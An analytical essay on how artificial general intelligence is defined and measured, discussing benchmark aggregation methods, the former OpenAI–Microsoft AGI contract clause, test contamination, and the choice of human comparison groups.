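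One result even supports the case for a single threshold. Majumdar shows that, for a fixed list of tasks, a system's lowest possible average over all mixes of those tasks equals its score on its worst task. So a system that reaches the pass mark on every task on the list will pass under any mix. The test's designers still have to write the list, but they don't have to decide how common each task is.

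Majumdar's claim that no computable procedure can certify AGI rests on Rice's theorem, by which no program can examine the code of every possible program and always decide correctly whether its behaviour has some property. But the theorem concerns programs that might run forever. Majumdar's systems have fixed limits on time and memory, so an examiner can run one and wait for it to finish. Even if the theorem applied, it would rule out only a certifier that was right about every possible system. An examiner could still test one system on a large sample of tasks and report how likely the verdict was to be wrong.

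Majumdar's starting point still holds. GPT-5.2 did far better on GDPval than on the Remote Labor Index, so a claim about its ability at "work" means little without naming the work. That is a reason to specify a threshold properly, and Majumdar's own definition has a pass mark once someone has made all the choices it requires.

### Drawing a line anyway

People rely on many thresholds that don't mark a natural break. A driver just over the alcohol limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it, but the police and the courts need a fixed limit.

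Forecasters also need a threshold. The forecasting website Metaculus has a question about when machines will reach parity with human intelligence, which it defines by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this as the kind of definition that rewards building systems to beat a test. The criticism is fair, but without some such criterion, nobody could tell whose forecast was right. Fletcher and Khan describe Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which includes the claim that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. A judge who had to rule on that claim would also need a threshold, because the fact that ability comes in degrees wouldn't settle it.

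A graded scale, such as Google DeepMind's five levels, makes any single threshold somewhat less important, but it requires defining several boundaries instead of one. Fletcher and Khan note that DeepMind's scale doesn't settle which tasks should count.

Replacing AGI with another undefined goal does not help either. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and plan to "define what that means" at that point. If they wait until then to define the goal, outsiders will find it hard to tell whether they have missed it.

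### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a great deal of money depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. In July 2019, Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company. Announcing the deal, OpenAI (2019) said it intended to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It described an AGI as a system that could master a field to world-expert level, and master more fields than any one human. Its charter, published a year earlier, had set a different standard, based on economically valuable work, so a system could meet one standard and not the other.

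OpenAI later made the exclusion explicit. In an explanation quoted by VentureBeat, it said that its nonprofit's board would decide when the company had "attained AGI", and that Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover an AGI system. OpenAI's *Our structure* no longer includes this rule. Fortune (2025) described the power to declare AGI as possible leverage over Microsoft, which reportedly worried that OpenAI would do so too early.

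OpenAI and Microsoft also seem to have tried a financial definition of AGI. Simon Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026) quotes a report by The Information about an undisclosed 2023 agreement, under which OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. The companies' deal announcements don't give this figure. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but people could still disagree about how much a system could earn.

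In October 2025, the companies took the final decision away from OpenAI. OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but did not say who would sit on the panel or what test they would use. OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement in February confirming that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged. Two months later, Microsoft (2026) announced terms based on dates:

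| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether OpenAI has AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and a panel verifies it | No decision needed |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Excludes AGI | Through 2032, including AGI, but exclusive only until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Commercial terms exclude AGI | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

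Microsoft's April announcement said the payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", without mentioning AGI. Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. The Decoder reported outright that the clause was gone, and Brockman's September remark about the contract confirmed it.

While the panel arrangement lasted, OpenAI was paying Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. Those payments would have stopped once the panel verified AGI, so OpenAI had a financial reason to want the claim verified and Microsoft had one to want it rejected, even if they agreed on every fact about the model.

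Reuters compares the AGI clause with early catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster strikes. After a hurricane in 2008, a reinsurer and its bondholders disputed for five years what the bond covered. Newer bonds tend to use triggers that anyone can observe, such as the wind speed at a particular place. These triggers work because both sides can check the same measurement, even though wind doesn't suddenly become destructive at the chosen speed. The AGI clause had no such measurement.

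The case is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that a declaration of AGI would have no implications for businesses, since at the time one could have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's best technology. But the clause had these effects because two companies had agreed to them, not because of anything a machine would suddenly do. Its removal also doesn't show that a workable test was impossible, because the companies wanted other changes too, including OpenAI's freedom to sell through any cloud provider.

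AGI may still matter in another of OpenAI's deals. Reuters mentions a report that a large investment by Amazon could depend on whether OpenAI goes public or achieves AGI. In the Microsoft deal, though, declaring AGI no longer has financial consequences. Brockman could announce the "AGI era" in September without a panel's agreement, and Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

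## Why an average of test scores does not settle the question

With no panel and no agreed test, people often judge how close a machine is to AGI by its average score over many benchmarks. One lucky result can't move such an average far, and a rising average is decent evidence that systems are improving. But whoever calculates the average must decide which tests to include and how far a strength can make up for a weakness, and those decisions can matter more than the test results.

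### When strengths make up for weaknesses

A scoring rule allows compensation if a high score on one ability can make up for a low score on another, as it can in an average. This is often reasonable. A student who is poor at history can still earn a good degree by doing well in everything else. But compensation is not reasonable when an ability is essential, as braking is for a lorry driver, because steering well can't make up for never braking.

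GPT-5's overall score depends heavily on the rule used to combine its scores for separate abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues gave it ten scores, which as fractions of full marks are 0.9, 1, 1, 0.7, 0.4, 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3. Their ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, is 57%. Their geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, is zero because GPT-5 scored nothing for storing long-term memories. The minimum, which counts only the weakest ability, is also zero.

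Fares Fourati, who wrote *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* in October 2025, treats these rules as members of one family. The generalised mean of *n* scores is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) / n)<sup>1/p</sup>

where the exponent *p* controls compensation. The lower it is, the more the weak scores pull down the result:

| *p* | Name | GPT-5 |
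|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 57% |
| 0.5 | – | 49% |
| 0 (as a limit) | Geometric mean | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0% |
| −∞ (as a limit) | Minimum | 0% |

Fourati thinks the arithmetic mean is too generous because mental abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory, for instance, and lasting learning needs long-term memory. Hendrycks and his co-authors partly agree, since they compare a mind to an engine limited by its weakest component.

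The stricter rules don't handle scores of zero well, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth. The geometric mean of 16% in his table for GPT-5 depends on this choice. A floor of a thousandth would have given about 31%, and a floor of a billionth about 8%, even though GPT-5's memory would have been equally bad in each case.

His own proposal, the coherence measure, avoids choosing a single exponent. It is the average of M<sub>p</sub> as *p* runs from −1 to 1:

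C = ½ ∫<sub>−1</sub><sup>1</sup> M<sub>p</sub> dp

GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%. The floor matters much less here, because using a true zero instead would lower GPT-5's result only to about 22%.

The coherence measure also has odd consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues warned about a system with a 90% average and no long-term memory. That system must score 100% on the other nine abilities, which gives it a coherence score of about 36%. A system that scored 36% on all ten abilities would get the same coherence score, but it is hard to believe the two are equally close to AGI.

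Fourati also tried raising GPT-5's score for memory storage to 30% and leaving its other scores unchanged. With the published scores, this raises the ordinary average by three points, to 60%, but more than doubles the coherence measure, to about 54%. An examiner could produce that jump without any change in the machine by deciding to count good note-taking as a kind of memory.

Strict rules also depend on how finely an examiner divides the abilities. GPT-5's 60% for hearing is the sum of full marks for recognising speech, most of the marks for its voice, and none for rhythm, musical judgement or telling speech sounds apart. When Fourati combined these parts with a geometric mean instead, the hearing score fell to nearly zero. On-the-spot reasoning fell from 70% to 19%. An examiner could lower most people's scores in the same way by dividing each ability until one of its parts was something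 they lacked. A geometric mean would give the deaf professor zero, although she would lose little more than ten points under the ordinary average.

The blog post *On Jaggedness* (2026) makes a different objection to judging by the worst score. If a machine's abilities are very uneven, its average will be far above human level by the time its weakest ability reaches that level. Anyone who waits for the weakest ability to catch up will therefore notice a powerful machine very late. The post adds that the best performance matters more when one success is enough, as with a mathematical proof, and the worst matters more when a single failure could be a catastrophe.

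This is a good reason not to use the weakest score as a warning of AI's imminent effects on the world, but a weaker reason to ignore that score when asking whether a machine has human breadth. That breadth includes any ability that almost every adult has.

The same post describes a hypothetical job in which output is calculated by multiplying together the worker's skill at each task, so having almost no skill at one task reduces the output to almost nothing. A machine with uneven skills could still be very valuable in such a job if a person did the tasks it was bad at. But the pair's success wouldn't show that the machine was general, because the person would be making up for its gaps.

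### Percentages that share no unit

Every kind of mean assumes that the scores are comparable in the first place. Those that OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 are not:

| Benchmark | Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | Best other model in OpenAI's table |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 97.6% | 87.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 96.0% | 95.3% |
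| OSWorld 2.0 | Using a computer | 72.6% | 70.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Working at a command line | 57.9% | 55.8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 57.2% | 65.0% |
| AutomationBench | Professional work | 41.4% | 31.4% |

Astra's percentages alone don't show that it is brilliant at mathematics and poor at professional work. Of the six tests, it scores lowest on AutomationBench, but it also has one of its clearest leads over other models on that test. Its percentage is higher on Humanity's Last Exam, yet Claude Fable 5.1 beats it there by almost eight points.

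A percentage score depends on how hard the designers made the test. A child who gets 90% in a spelling test for six-year-olds and 40% in a university physics exam may well be an average speller and a prodigy at physics. The six scores in the table have a mean of about 70%, but adding easier mathematics problems or harder office tasks could raise or lower it substantially.

The scoring methods also differ. The OSWorld score includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark on which Astra scored 63.4%, adjusts scores for answer length. For a test based on string quartets, OpenAI reports 1 minus an error rate, which comes to 0.84. OpenAI's table has no column for human scores, so it doesn't show which of these results are above human level.

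Fourati argues that GPT-5's coherence of 24% is more believable than its 57% average because 24% is closer to the model's results on ARC-AGI-2, the second set of coloured-grid puzzles, where two versions scored about 18% and 10%. But the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human mental ability measure different things, so their closeness doesn't support the 24% figure. It would be just as wrong to infer from Astra's current score of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 that Astra is 95% of the way to AGI.

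### Measuring how uneven a system is

A team at Google DeepMind has proposed a common unit, namely how far a system's score is from that of people. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, start by converting the score on each task *i* into a z-score:

z<sub>i</sub> = (x<sub>i</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) / σ<sub>i</sub>

Here x<sub>i</sub> is the model's score, μ<sub>i</sub> is the human average and σ<sub>i</sub> is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores spread around that average. They cap z-scores at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that one enormous lead can't swamp everything else. The jaggedness index is then the standard deviation of the model's own z-scores around their mean, z̄:

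J = √( ((z<sub>1</sub> − z̄)<sup>2</sup> + … + (z<sub>N</sub> − z̄)<sup>2</sup>) / N )

Their worked example uses two tests, a mathematics competition called AIME 2025 and the original ARC-AGI puzzles:

| | Human average (standard deviation) | Gemini 2.5 Pro | z-score | Gemini 3 Pro | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 6.24 (3.5) | 13.20 | 1.99 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 64.2% (22.8) | 41% | −1.02 | 75% | 0.47 |
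| **Mean z-score** | | | **0.49** | | **1.38** |
| **Jaggedness index** | | | **1.50** | | **0.91** |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores of 1.99 in mathematics and −1.02 on the puzzles have a mean of 0.49. Each score is about 1.50 away from that mean, so the index is 1.50. The model was far above the human average at mathematics but, if people's scores follow a bell curve, in roughly the bottom 16% at the puzzles. Someone who saw only the mean would think it was somewhat better than people in general. Gemini 3 Pro did better on both tests, and its two scores were closer together.

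Part of that evenness comes from the limits of the tests. The maximum AIME score is 15, which is only 2.50 standard deviations above the human average. Gemini 3 Pro had almost no room left to improve at mathematics, whereas its puzzle score could still rise by 25 points. A model can therefore look more balanced just because its best score has reached the top of the scale.

The example also mixes two kinds of human baseline. Morris and colleagues describe the mathematics average as an expert one, but don't describe the puzzle average that way. Most adults would find AIME problems very difficult, so a comparison with the general public might well push the model's mathematics z-score to the cap of 3. The index for Gemini 2.5 Pro would then rise from 1.50 to 2.01 with no change in the model. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers only to illustrate the method, but a real use of the index would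 need comparable groups of people for all the tests.

An index of zero means that a system is equally far above or below people at every task. A program that was equally bad at everything would score zero, so the index is little evidence of generality unless one also knows the system's level of ability. Morris and colleagues recognise this. They describe progress towards AGI as a rising floor of general ability, with spikes of special talent above it, and want the index to accompany measurements of the floor.

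Dhar and colleagues noticed that an average can also hide which tasks a model fails. Suppose two models each pass 70 of 100 tasks. One passes the 70 easiest, and the other fails 30 easy ones but passes all the hard ones. The first is much more predictable, because a user who knows how hard a task is can guess whether the model will manage it. Dhar and colleagues therefore plot success against difficulty and define generality as 1 divided by the spread of the resulting curve.

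The plot is a good idea, but the formula can give a weaker model a higher generality score. A model that passes every task up to difficulty 5 and nothing beyond has a generality of about 0.31. A model that passes every task up to difficulty 10 has only 0.11, because its successes cover a wider range of difficulty. The second model can do everything the first can and more, so it makes no sense to call it less general.

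### Choosing the tests and their weights

Hendrycks and colleagues weight ten abilities equally but say that other weights could also be reasonable. GPT-5 scored highest in general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, and reasoning. An examiner who thought these four mattered most might give each of them 20% of the weight and divide the remaining 20% among the other six. With the same test results, GPT-5's total would rise from 57% to 79%. It would fall to 46% if each of the four counted for 5% and the other six shared the remaining 80%.

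Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, looked for weights that would not depend on anyone's opinion of what matters, or on human beings at all. They imagine an agent acting in an environment that sends it observations and rewards. Chess is one such environment, and a game in which the agent only has to alternate between "up" and "down" is another. The agent's universal intelligence is

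Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

The symbol π stands for the agent, and μ for one environment in the set E, which contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The formula is in effect a weighted average of the agent's results, in which each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. An environment that takes 13 bits to describe counts one eighth as much as one that takes 10.

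The set of environments is infinite, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Somebody who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next. A more complicated formula also fits the first four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be marked wrong on an IQ test. Weighting environments by simplicity rewards agents that make the sensible guess.

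Under this measure, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at the highest level, scores lower than a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to rewards. This ranking is sensible for generality, because Deep Blue can only play chess, which is one fairly complex environment with a small weight, while the simple program does a little better than chance in almost every environment.

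The drawback is that almost all the weight goes to environments far simpler than any human job. A program that described a hospital ward would be enormously long, so a machine's ability to run a ward would hardly affect its score. The weights also depend partly on the choice of programming language, which affects the length of the shortest program. Legg and Hutter reply that for reasonable languages the difference is a small constant. But because weights halve with every bit, a difference of ten bits changes a weight about a thousandfold.

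Nobody can calculate the measure exactly, because no general procedure can find the shortest program for every environment. Researchers can approximate this definition of intelligence, but it doesn't specify what score counts as human-level.

In practice, companies and research groups choose a manageable set of benchmarks, and the choice can change which model comes first. Two groups published composite scores for Astra in September 2026. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's overall score for what models can do. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) used two indexes made by that company, which tests AI models independently:

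| Index | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 166 | 164 | 162 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61 | 66 | 61 |
| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67 | 70 | 65 |

Astra is first on Epoch AI's index, but on the Intelligence Index it is five points behind Fable 5.1 and level with its own predecessor. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)*, the Intelligence Index combines nine evaluations, including tests of science, long documents, banking tasks and office work. The two rankings can differ without either group having made a mistake, because Astra's performance is uneven across subjects. Lee found that Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of Epoch's index but trailed Fable 5.1 on the software version, by 164 to 167. An index that includes more mathematics will therefore make Astra look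 better.

### Whether the scores are real

The individual scores may also be too high if a model saw the test items or their answers during training, which researchers call contamination. A contaminated test partly measures how well the model remembers the answers.

OpenAI checked for this with ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Astra scored 100%. Descriptions of old vulnerabilities are widely available online, so OpenAI built another version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on that version, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell even further, from 78.5% to 5.5%.

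Contamination may explain the drop, but the new items may also have been harder. The drop is still a reason not to treat the original 100% as complete mastery of such attacks. The newer test also provides evidence of real ability. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unknown vulnerabilities, which it can't have remembered from its training data.

Hendrycks and colleagues accuse some companies of training on data very similar to the tests, and recommend that examiners rephrase questions or write similar new ones. This would catch a model that had memorised exact wording, but it would be less effective against a model trained on thousands of variations of the same puzzle, since the new question might be just another variation.

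Contamination is especially a problem for averages because it affects some tests more than others. A model is far more likely to have seen the answers to an old public test than to a new private one. If half the tests in an index are old and public, a company could raise its model's average without improving the abilities that the other half measure.

### Whether the tests measure the right ability

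A model can also legitimately score high on a test that measures something other than the intended ability. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. GPT-5 did badly on Haznitrama and colleagues' memory game because it had trouble with pictures, so the game had poor construct validity for that model.

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish solving a dataset from solving a task, and they usually treat success on a dataset as necessary but not sufficient for an ability. If the task is finding a way through a maze, a dataset might contain 500 mazes drawn with black lines on white paper. A model that solved all 500 might still fail on a photograph of a garden maze.

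One way to check a test is to see whether it predicts anything else. Dhar and colleagues compared models' scores on the puzzles in the first two ARC-AGI benchmarks with their results on LMArena, where people vote for the reply they prefer. People did not consistently prefer the models that did better at the puzzles. Puzzle scores also did not reliably predict performance on school science questions, programming questions, or extracting names and other details from text. They conclude that benchmarks of "intelligence" are poor guides to practical use.

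LMArena is a doubtful standard for this purpose because people may vote for a reply that is friendly or well laid out. GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended heavily on its persona, and LMArena voters could reward the same kind of charm. Results on practical tasks are more relevant, and they suggest that a puzzle score is evidence only of skill at puzzles until someone shows that it predicts other abilities.

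Morris and colleagues also suggest comparing a model's benchmark profile with the strengths and weaknesses its users notice. If a model gets top marks for writing but its users constantly complain about its letters, the writing test may not represent the letters people need. The users may also be giving poor instructions, so a mismatch shows where to investigate but not what is wrong.

### How much one number can predict

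The best defence of averages is that scores on different tests tend to be correlated. A model that is better than others at mathematics is usually better at programming and science as well. If one common factor explains most of the differences between models, the exact weights hardly matter, because any sensible average will rank the models in much the same order. An index like Epoch AI's would then be a good summary even though someone had to choose what to include.

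Krakauer found considerable support for this by comparing results on eight benchmarks, two at a time. All 28 pairs were positively correlated, with a mean correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

One number predicts a lot about how models compare. Among Krakauer's 19 models, a single factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores on five benchmarks. This partly reflected the models' ages, so he estimated how well each model should do given its release date and measured how far above or below that estimate it scored. The common factor still accounted for 77% of the differences. He also cites a study of 591 models by Ilić and Gignac, which put the figure at about 66%.

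Krakauer also argues that the common factor is weakening. It accounted for 92% of the differences on the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 77% among seven released from April to September 2024. He attributes the drop to companies beginning to specialise, after they had all followed the same approach of training larger models on more data.

This is only suggestive, because each group has just seven models. Krakauer's statistical checks confirmed the common factor every time he tested for it, but never confirmed a second one. Lee's results for 2026 fit the idea of specialisation, since the order of Astra and Fable 5.1 reverses between mathematics and software, but two models from two companies can't establish a trend.

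Even a very strong common factor would not show whether a model has reached AGI, because it describes differences between models and can't reveal a weakness they all share. GPT-4 and GPT-5, for example, both scored zero for storing long-term memories. If every model in a study did the same, that ability would contribute nothing to the correlations, and the common factor could account for all the differences between the models even though each one forgot every conversation when it ended.

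For the same reason, Krakauer goes too far when he treats the claim that a model is approaching AGI as a claim about how benchmark scores correlate. The scores of a group of models could have a very strong common factor even if all the models were far below human level, or a weak one even if they were all far above it. Somebody would have to give people the same tests to find out where they would fall on Epoch AI's index.

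A machine that matched people in every mental ability ought to do well on any fair selection of tests that people do well on, so a poor average on such tests is good evidence that a system is not an AGI. But a system can have a high average and still have a serious gap in its abilities. High averages may also fail to show how two models differ at work, as Epoch AI found when it gave its own office tasks to GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

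## Which people the machine should be compared with

Before giving people the tests behind Epoch AI's index, researchers would have to decide which people to test. A machine that translates Welsh passably is far better at it than the average adult, who knows no Welsh, but worse than the average Welsh translator. "Human level" could mean the level of either group.

### Legg and Marcus in 2023

In 2023, Shane Legg wrote on X that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. He thought AGI wasn't far off, and he took it as a sign of progress that some people now wanted a standard so high that most humans would fail it. Marcus replied in his newsletter that Legg was lowering the standard, which he compared to dropping a basketball rim from ten feet to seven.

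Part of the reply was that machines couldn't meet even the lower standard. Marcus doubted that they could cope with odd situations on the road, answer questions about a film they had just watched, or follow the rules of chess after an explanation. He thought ordinary people could do these things, so the failures would have counted against machines by Legg's own definition, but they aren't a reason to compare machines with a different group of people.

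His calculator example is such an argument. Most people are bad at multiplying long numbers, but nobody would buy a calculator just because it was better than the average person. We expect it to be right every time. He wrote that an AGI should do what people ask when it can, recognize when it can't, and decline in those cases.

This argument is persuasive for products. A hospital that wants software to check drug doses has no reason to accept an average person's error rate. But someone who makes mistakes in long multiplication is still generally intelligent, so "human-level" can't require a calculator's accuracy. Marcus's definition requires "resourcefulness and reliability comparable to (or beyond) human intelligence", which a machine could meet while making as many mistakes as people do. Most adults can also multiply long numbers almost perfectly if they are allowed to use a phone, so how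 much the two men disagree about arithmetic depends partly on whether typical people get to use their usual tools.

Marcus also argued that Legg had moved the goalposts. About 18 months earlier, Marcus had offered Elon Musk a bet on when AGI would arrive, based on five tasks, and he recalled that people in the field had generally thought the criteria reasonable. Ordinary people can do three of the tasks: understanding a film, understanding a novel, and cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. The other two were writing a 10,000-line program without bugs and converting mathematical proofs from ordinary language into symbols. Gubrud's original definition of AGI supports Marcus, since it included planning battles.

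The list looks odd now, though, because GPT-6 Astra has formalised a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which very few people could do, but can't boil an egg without a robot. How hard a task is for people is a poor guide to when machines will manage it, so a machine could pass the two specialist tasks on the list and still fail the other three.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and Einstein

Legg later gave the two standards separate names in a Google DeepMind podcast interview, *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, dated 11 December 2025. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including exceptional achievements such as a new scientific theory or a symphony.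 Artificial superintelligence lies beyond both.

Demis Hassabis reserves the plain term "AGI" for something close to the second. At Davos in January 2026, he told Alex Kantrowitz that he meant a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". In the transcript (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*), that includes proposing a breakthrough conjecture as well as proving one, and founding a new kind of art as Picasso or Mozart did. He also included physical intelligence, which most other definitions leave out, and gave elite athletes as his example. He applies the same standard to games in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what’s still needed for AGI*, where he grants that a machine can play Go at world-champion level and asks whether one could have invented Go.

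Kantrowitz objected that a system like that would be a superintelligence. Hassabis disagreed, because individual people have done these things, however rarely. He would use "superintelligence" for abilities outside the human range, such as thinking in 14 dimensions.

Hassabis's answer works for each achievement on its own, but less well for the whole list, because Einstein did not write Mozart's operas and neither of them was an elite athlete. Hassabis refers to what the "human brain architecture" can do, so perhaps he is comparing the machine with the human brain as a type. But that type of brain produced a physicist and a composer in two different people. An equivalent test for AI would require one design to produce both when trained separately for each field. That is easier than requiring a single trained system to be both.

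In February, DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis told a summit in New Delhi that his definition of AGI had never changed and proposed an "Einstein test", as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported. QbitAI's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), a Chinese article about a later interview, describes a version in which the AI receives only scientific knowledge from before 1901 and must work out for itself what Einstein published in 1905, including special relativity.

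Passing would be very strong evidence of originality, but failing would show very little about general intelligence, since the other physicists of 1905 had the same knowledge and didn't write those papers. Testers would also need to check the training data carefully, because a single modern footnote could give the answer away.

Both standards now coexist in one organisation, the DeepMind Institute. Google DeepMind launched it in September 2026, and Legg and Hassabis are two of its three directors. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that the institute's opening essay defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. Minimal and full AGI differ on whether that means a typical brain or Einstein's.

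### From the unskilled to the best in the world

Other researchers have chosen groups between these two. The choice matters most for skills that only some people have, such as programming:

| Comparison group | Who uses it | What it means for programming |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled people | *Levels of AGI*, lowest grade | Match someone who has never programmed |
| Typical adults | Legg, for minimal AGI | The task hardly counts, because most adults can't program |
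| Educated adults | Hendrycks and colleagues; Burnell and colleagues | Match people who may have had a few lessons at school |
| Skilled adults | *Levels of AGI*, middle grades | Reach a set percentile of people who can program |
| Professionals | GDPval and the Remote Labor Index | Match someone who programs for a living |
| The best specialists | Hassabis; Legg, for full AGI | Match the most inventive programmers |

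The grades come from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, the Google DeepMind proposal with five levels. To reach a level, a general system must perform at least that well on most non-physical tasks. The paper also places several older definitions on the scale:

| Level | Minimum performance | Definitions that fit |
|---|---|---|
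| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | The view that language models of 2023 were already AGI |
| Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Legg's |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | – |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | OpenAI's charter |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone | Artificial superintelligence |

Two people can agree on everything a machine does and still rate it three levels apart if one uses the Noema essay's idea of AGI and the other uses OpenAI's.

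"Skilled" means having the skill in question. To test writing in English, the machine is compared only with adults who are literate and fluent in it. This avoids giving a machine credit for beating people who never learned the task. Suppose 50 of a town's 1,000 adults can program, and a machine programs better than 30 of them. It is at the 98th percentile of the town but only the 60th percentile of its programmers, and an employer needs the second figure.

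Deciding who has the skill is difficult. If the examiner also counted 250 people who once took a weekend course, the machine would beat 280 out of 300 and rise from Competent to Expert at programming without having improved. A test based on skilled adults therefore needs a rule for who counts as skilled at each task, such as having a certificate or a year's experience, and the examiner should set it before seeing the machine's results.

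Morris and colleagues, who proposed the jaggedness index, see a use for comparing AI with both ordinary adults and experts. Data on ordinary adults may be easier to find, but experts are the better comparison when the question is about safety or jobs. For example, a company worried about AI-assisted hacking would learn more from comparing a model with professional hackers than with ordinary adults.

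### Standards that no single person meets

A machine that had to match the best specialist in every field would be competing with a person who doesn't exist. The best heart surgeon is not also the best tax lawyer. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a similar composite on a smaller scale, a "best first-run playthrough" for each of ARC Prize's video games. It combines the fewest moves any tester needed on each level. The levels can come from different testers, so perhaps nobody ever played that well from start to finish. ARC Prize uses it only as a reference point.

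Comparing a machine with a composite of specialists from every field does have a practical use. A patient with chest pain chooses between the machine and a cardiologist, and the cardiologist's ignorance of tax law is irrelevant to that choice. Society can call on a different specialist for every problem, so a machine would have to match all of them before it could replace them all. But falling short of the composite can't show that a machine lacks general intelligence, because every human falls short of it too.

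Even the middle levels of the DeepMind scale combine the skills of different people. Many people can speak Welsh, write programs or play bridge as well as the median person with that skill, but hardly anyone can do all three. A machine that matched the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks would therefore have more skills than anyone alive.

More surprisingly, the same problem arises with the standard of being above the median in all ten mental faculties on Burnell and colleagues' list. Only about 0.1% of people would meet it if the faculties were independent, but real abilities are correlated. The estimate below allows for this and is the author's own calculation, not one from the DeepMind paper.

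Suppose that scores on the ten faculties follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in ten dimensions) and that every pair has a correlation of 0.5. One can then write a person's score on faculty *i*, measured from the median, as

X<sub>i</sub> = (Z<sub>i</sub> − Z<sub>0</sub>) / √2

where Z<sub>0</sub>, Z<sub>1</sub>, …, Z<sub>10</sub> are eleven independent draws from the same bell curve. The person is above the median on faculty *i* exactly when Z<sub>i</sub> is larger than Z<sub>0</sub>. To be above it on all ten, Z<sub>0</sub> must be the smallest of the eleven draws. Each draw is equally likely to be the smallest, so the chance is 1 in 11.

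The same reasoning gives the share of people who pass if the examiner forgives a few weaknesses:

| Above the median in | If faculties were independent | If every correlation were 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.1% | 9% |
| At least nine | 1% | 18% |
| At least eight | 5% | 27% |
| At least six | 38% | 45% |

A correlation of 0.5 is a simplification, but a plausible one. A single common component would then account for 55% of the differences between people, which is within the 40–60% range Krakauer gives for typical studies. The share of people above the median in all ten would be about 1 in 23 if the component accounted for 40%, and about 1 in 9 if it accounted for 60%.

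So roughly nine out of ten people in the comparison group would fail a test that requires only better-than-median ability in everything. This makes Marcus's charge that Legg had settled for beating "Joe Sixpack" seem unfair. A typical person's strengths and weaknesses roughly balance, whereas Legg wants a machine with virtually no weaknesses. The pass rate also depends heavily on whether the test requires better-than-median ability in "all", "virtually all" or "most" faculties. If "most" means at least six of the ten, nearly half of people pass.

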